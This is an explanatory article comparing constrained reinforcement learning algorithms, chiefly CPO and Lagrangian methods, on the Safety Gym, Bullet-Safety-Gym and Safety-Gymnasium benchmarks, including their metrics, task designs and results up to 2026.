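In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Safety Gym, one of three robots has to cross a cluttered floor. Point turns and moves forwards or backwards, Car has two wheels with separate motors, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each.

There are also three tasks. In Goal the robot drives to a target position, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a target. A new target appears after each success until the episode ends.

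The robot has five kinds of things to avoid:

- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through at a cost
- vases, which are fragile blocks
- pillars, which don't move
- buttons other than the highlighted one
- gremlins, which are moving objects

Each of the nine robot-task combinations has three levels. Level 0 has nothing to avoid, level 1 has some unsafe objects, and level 2 has many more. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 constrained environments.

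Safety Gym randomises the layout every episode, so a memorised path fails and the robot has to find the unsafe objects with simulated range sensors. In Circle, the strip never moves, so a robot could learn one safe route and repeat it. Gather already scattered its apples and bombs at random, and Safety Gym's Goal task is rather like Gather with one apple at a time.

Ray and colleagues kept Circle in Safety Gym's code only as a debug task for checking that a robot can learn to move, and left it out of the benchmark.

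### Putting a number on safety during training

Ray and colleagues point out that the CPO paper and work by Chow and colleagues compared cost curves by eye, preferring algorithms whose curves seemed to have fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. They recommend instead comparing the final average return, the final cost return without discounting, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.

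Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, so the cost rate is at most 0.025 if the average training episode satisfies the limit. The cost rate includes every unsafe step, even those within the limit, because each one carries some risk.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can hide oscillation. A run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 per episode has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, but it is less stable. The cost rate can also hide high costs early in a long run. If a robot averages a cost of 100 per episode for the first tenth of training and 10 after that, its cost rate is 0.019, which is below the 0.025 of a run that stays at 25.

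Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use measures that would detect both problems better. They measure how often the average cost exceeds the limit after the first 30% of training, how many rounds of training the algorithm takes to get back under it, and how much return it keeps while doing so.

### CPO's advantage disappears

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments, with three random seeds each. The scores below are relative to PPO without constraints. The violation score is an algorithm's excess over the limit divided by PPO's excess, so 0 means the algorithm stayed within the limit.

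| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Cost rate, all 18 | Return, Doggo only | Violation, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but its excess over the cost limit was 59% of that of an algorithm that ignores cost. Ray and colleagues rank any policy over the limit below any policy within it, so CPO ranks below the Lagrangian methods. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the finding as "overturning a previous result in the field". Achiam was an author of both results.

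The Lagrangian methods look less impressive with Doggo, where they stayed close to the limit but earned almost no return. Similarly, a fixed penalty kept the 2017 ant safe but stopped it from learning to earn reward. Point and Car provide better evidence against CPO. With those robots, the Lagrangian methods earned 35% to 57% of PPO's return with violation scores of at most 0.054, while CPO's violation scores were about 0.36.

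### Why did CPO do worse?

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder than those in earlier tests. But the Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, so approximation errors alone may not explain why those methods worked better.

A likely reason is that CPO's updates don't take past violations into account. If CPO keeps underestimating the cost, it can repeat the error at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method keeps raising the weight on the cost until the error is corrected. Relying on past violations also made PDO slow to react in 2017.

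Ray and colleagues also left out cost shaping, which had given CPO a safety margin in most of the 2017 experiments. The ant nearly satisfied its limits without shaping, so the omission alone probably doesn't explain such large violations. Leaving it out could matter more on tasks where CPO's predictions are worse. The settings may also have contributed, since Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their results don't show the best each can do.

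In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, Gronauer (2022) got much better results from CPO without cost shaping. CPO met the limit on 13 of 16 tasks, including three of the four in which a robot must reach a series of goals, as in Safety Gym. Gronauer attributes the improvement to gradually reducing exploration noise (the randomness in the robot's actions) to zero during training.

However, that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. Gronauer also tuned CPO separately for each task, reported the best setting, and tested the final policies with the noise switched off. The trust regions were at most a tenth of their 2017 size, which should also reduce CPO's prediction errors.

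The paper that introduced Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested three implementations of CPO (its own, OpenAI's and Gronauer's) on four navigation tasks. All three exceeded the cost limit on every task, by a factor of 1.1 to 3.65. A bug in OpenAI's code is therefore unlikely to explain the 2019 result.

CPO in Gronauer's code had stayed within the limit on most of Gronauer's own tasks, but here its costs were 1.25 to 3.3 times the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian from the same code met the limit on all four. This supports the view that these environments are harder for CPO, although tuning the settings for each task might have helped.

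The gap was much smaller in 2026 experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, which used four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and the same limit of 25. CPO's average cost ranged from 25.0 to 33.3, and PPO-Lagrangian's from 22.0 to 26.8. On three of the four tasks, CPO was less than 10% over the limit. CPO does seem to have trouble with navigation tasks, but the problem can be smaller than the 2019 results suggested.

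### Both tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym

Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym runs on PyBullet, a free physics engine, while Safety Gym used MuJoCo, which was proprietary at the time. Bullet-Safety-Gym combines four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) with four tasks, including Circle and Gather.

The limits are 25 for Circle and 0.2 for Gather, both on undiscounted totals. A limit of 25 lets the ball spend 10% of its 250-step episode outside the strip, but the ant only 2.5% of its 1,000-step episode. The Gather limit matches the 2017 limit for the ant but is stricter, because episodes are twice as long and late collisions count in full.

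In the table, returns are relative to TRPO without constraints, and costs are relative to the limit, so a cost above 1 breaks it.

| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Car-Circle | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
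| Ball-Gather | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Car-Gather | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| Drone-Gather | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

On Circle, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both met the cost limit with every robot, but TRPO-Lagrangian got a higher return each time. This agrees with the FOCOPS results on Circle, where CPO had the lowest return of four algorithms at similar costs.

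CPO did better on Gather, where it met all four limits while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded two. Gronauer links the Lagrangian method's weaker performance to the rarity of apples and bombs. The tiny limit may also matter, because a small excess raises the penalty weight only slowly, as with PDO on the 2017 version of Gather.

PDO, the main method compared with CPO in 2017, also met all four Gather limits and earned more reward than CPO with the ball and the car. However, Gronauer evaluated only the final policies, while *Constrained Policy Optimization* had claimed that CPO stayed closer to the limit during training.

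### Circle returns in Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, which connects Python programs to MuJoCo. mujoco-py's developers stopped supporting it after 2021, which left Safety Gym awkward to install. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite to use MuJoCo directly, so researchers can install it with one command. They also fixed a fault that made Point and Car shake excessively.

Safety-Gymnasium added a racing car robot and an ant robot, as well as speed-limited running tasks, tasks with camera images as the only input, and tasks for several robots or for a pair of robotic hands. It also brought Circle back as a full task, but its task list does not include Gather.

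According to the documentation page Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, the task has three levels. Level 0 has no walls and no cost, level 1 has two walls, as in 2017, and level 2 has four. The robot starts each 500-step episode at a random point near the centre, facing a random direction, but the circle stays where it is. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+|r-r_{circle}|}\cdot\frac{-uy+vx}{r}$$

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (u, v) its velocity, r its distance from the centre and r_circle the radius of the circle. The 2017 formula did not divide by r. An ant at (10, 0), moving up at speed 1 on a circle of radius 10, earned 10 in 2017 and earns 1 under the new formula.

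The conflict between reward and safety barely changes. With the 2017 ant's measurements and a steady speed, a fully safe lap along the edges of the strip earns about 34% as much per step as a lap of the circle, compared with about 30% under the old formula. But returns in the two versions are on different scales, so the same penalty has a different effect in each. A fixed penalty of 1 per unsafe step was too small to keep the 2017 ant inside the strip, but under the new formula it would cancel all the reward the ant earns outside the strip at speed 1.

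Ji and colleagues tested level 1 with five robots and a limit of 25. CPO exceeded the limit with four of them, by 7% with the ant and by a factor of three with Car. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it with all five and PPO-Lagrangian with two. FOCOPS had earned the highest return on Ant-Circle in its own paper, but here it earned 2% of unconstrained PPO's return with the ant and still exceeded the limit. An algorithm's success on one version of Circle is evidently a poor predictor of how it will do on another.

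These scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, CPO's return with Point and Car was about 1.7 times PPO's, even though PPO had no cost limit. PPO could have learned the same policy, so it had probably not finished learning, and its return is a poor reference point. Second, PPO's cost with Doggo was 33 times the limit, or about 830 per episode. A 500-step episode can't reach that if each unsafe step adds 1, so either the experiments used longer episodes than the documentation describes or some steps added more than 1.

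### What researchers used in 2026

Circle's simplicity is still useful for experiments that need precise control over the constraints. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) uses the Bullet-Safety-Gym version with the ball, the car and the drone. It limits time outside the strip and penalizes the robot for moving too fast or too slowly. With a minimum speed, the robot can't stay safe by standing still inside the strip, which is the easiest way to be safe in the original Circle.

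LOCU is based on CPO and handles problems with several constraints. When two constraints are nearly the same, an algorithm like CPO can't reliably divide the penalty between them, and small estimation errors can produce very different updates. LOCU avoids this by converting the overlapping directions into perpendicular ones before calculating the update. To test it, Lim and Yoo added near-duplicate constraints to the ball's task.

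In the basic version of the test, LOCU met every limit with all three robots. With the ball and the drone, it also had the highest return of any algorithm that met every limit. The PPO-Lagrangian variants did not reliably follow the circle.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested their algorithm on 22 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including Circle. A larger cost budget generally brought a higher return on navigation tasks, but not on Circle. This may be because their largest budget, 25, covers only 5% of a 500-step episode. With the 2017 ant's measurements, leaving the strip for those 25 steps would add little more than a tenth to the return of a completely safe lap.

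Belouadah and colleagues used nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, five with speed limits and four with navigation, but not Circle. None of these three papers used Gather, though Agnihotri and colleagues still used Gather in 2024.

All three papers used newer suites instead of the 2017 software. A limit of 25 has become a convention, even though Ray and colleagues deliberately left the choice to the user. This makes results easier to compare than they were for Circle and Gather, but the limit still applies only to average cost. In one of Moghimi and Ávila Pires's experiments, a policy trained to limit its average cost achieved 24.4, yet 36% of its episodes went over 25. When they penalized only the cost above the limit, that share fell to 9% and the return fell by 2%.

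Safety-Gymnasium also inherited Safety Gym's practice of combining all unsafe events into one cost. On a task with hazards and vases, Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried separate limits for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. Their robot earned a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45 with separate limits, compared with 12.5 at a cost of 17.2 with a single limit. Combining all unsafe events into one cost can therefore reduce both reward and safety.

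Moghimi and Ávila Pires also warn that researchers who use the same suite don't always test under the same conditions. Some change the simulation's time step or switch off the random layouts, and either change can substantially affect the return and cost a robot can achieve. Without random layouts, a robot can also memorise a safe path again, which is the weakness Safety Gym was meant to fix.
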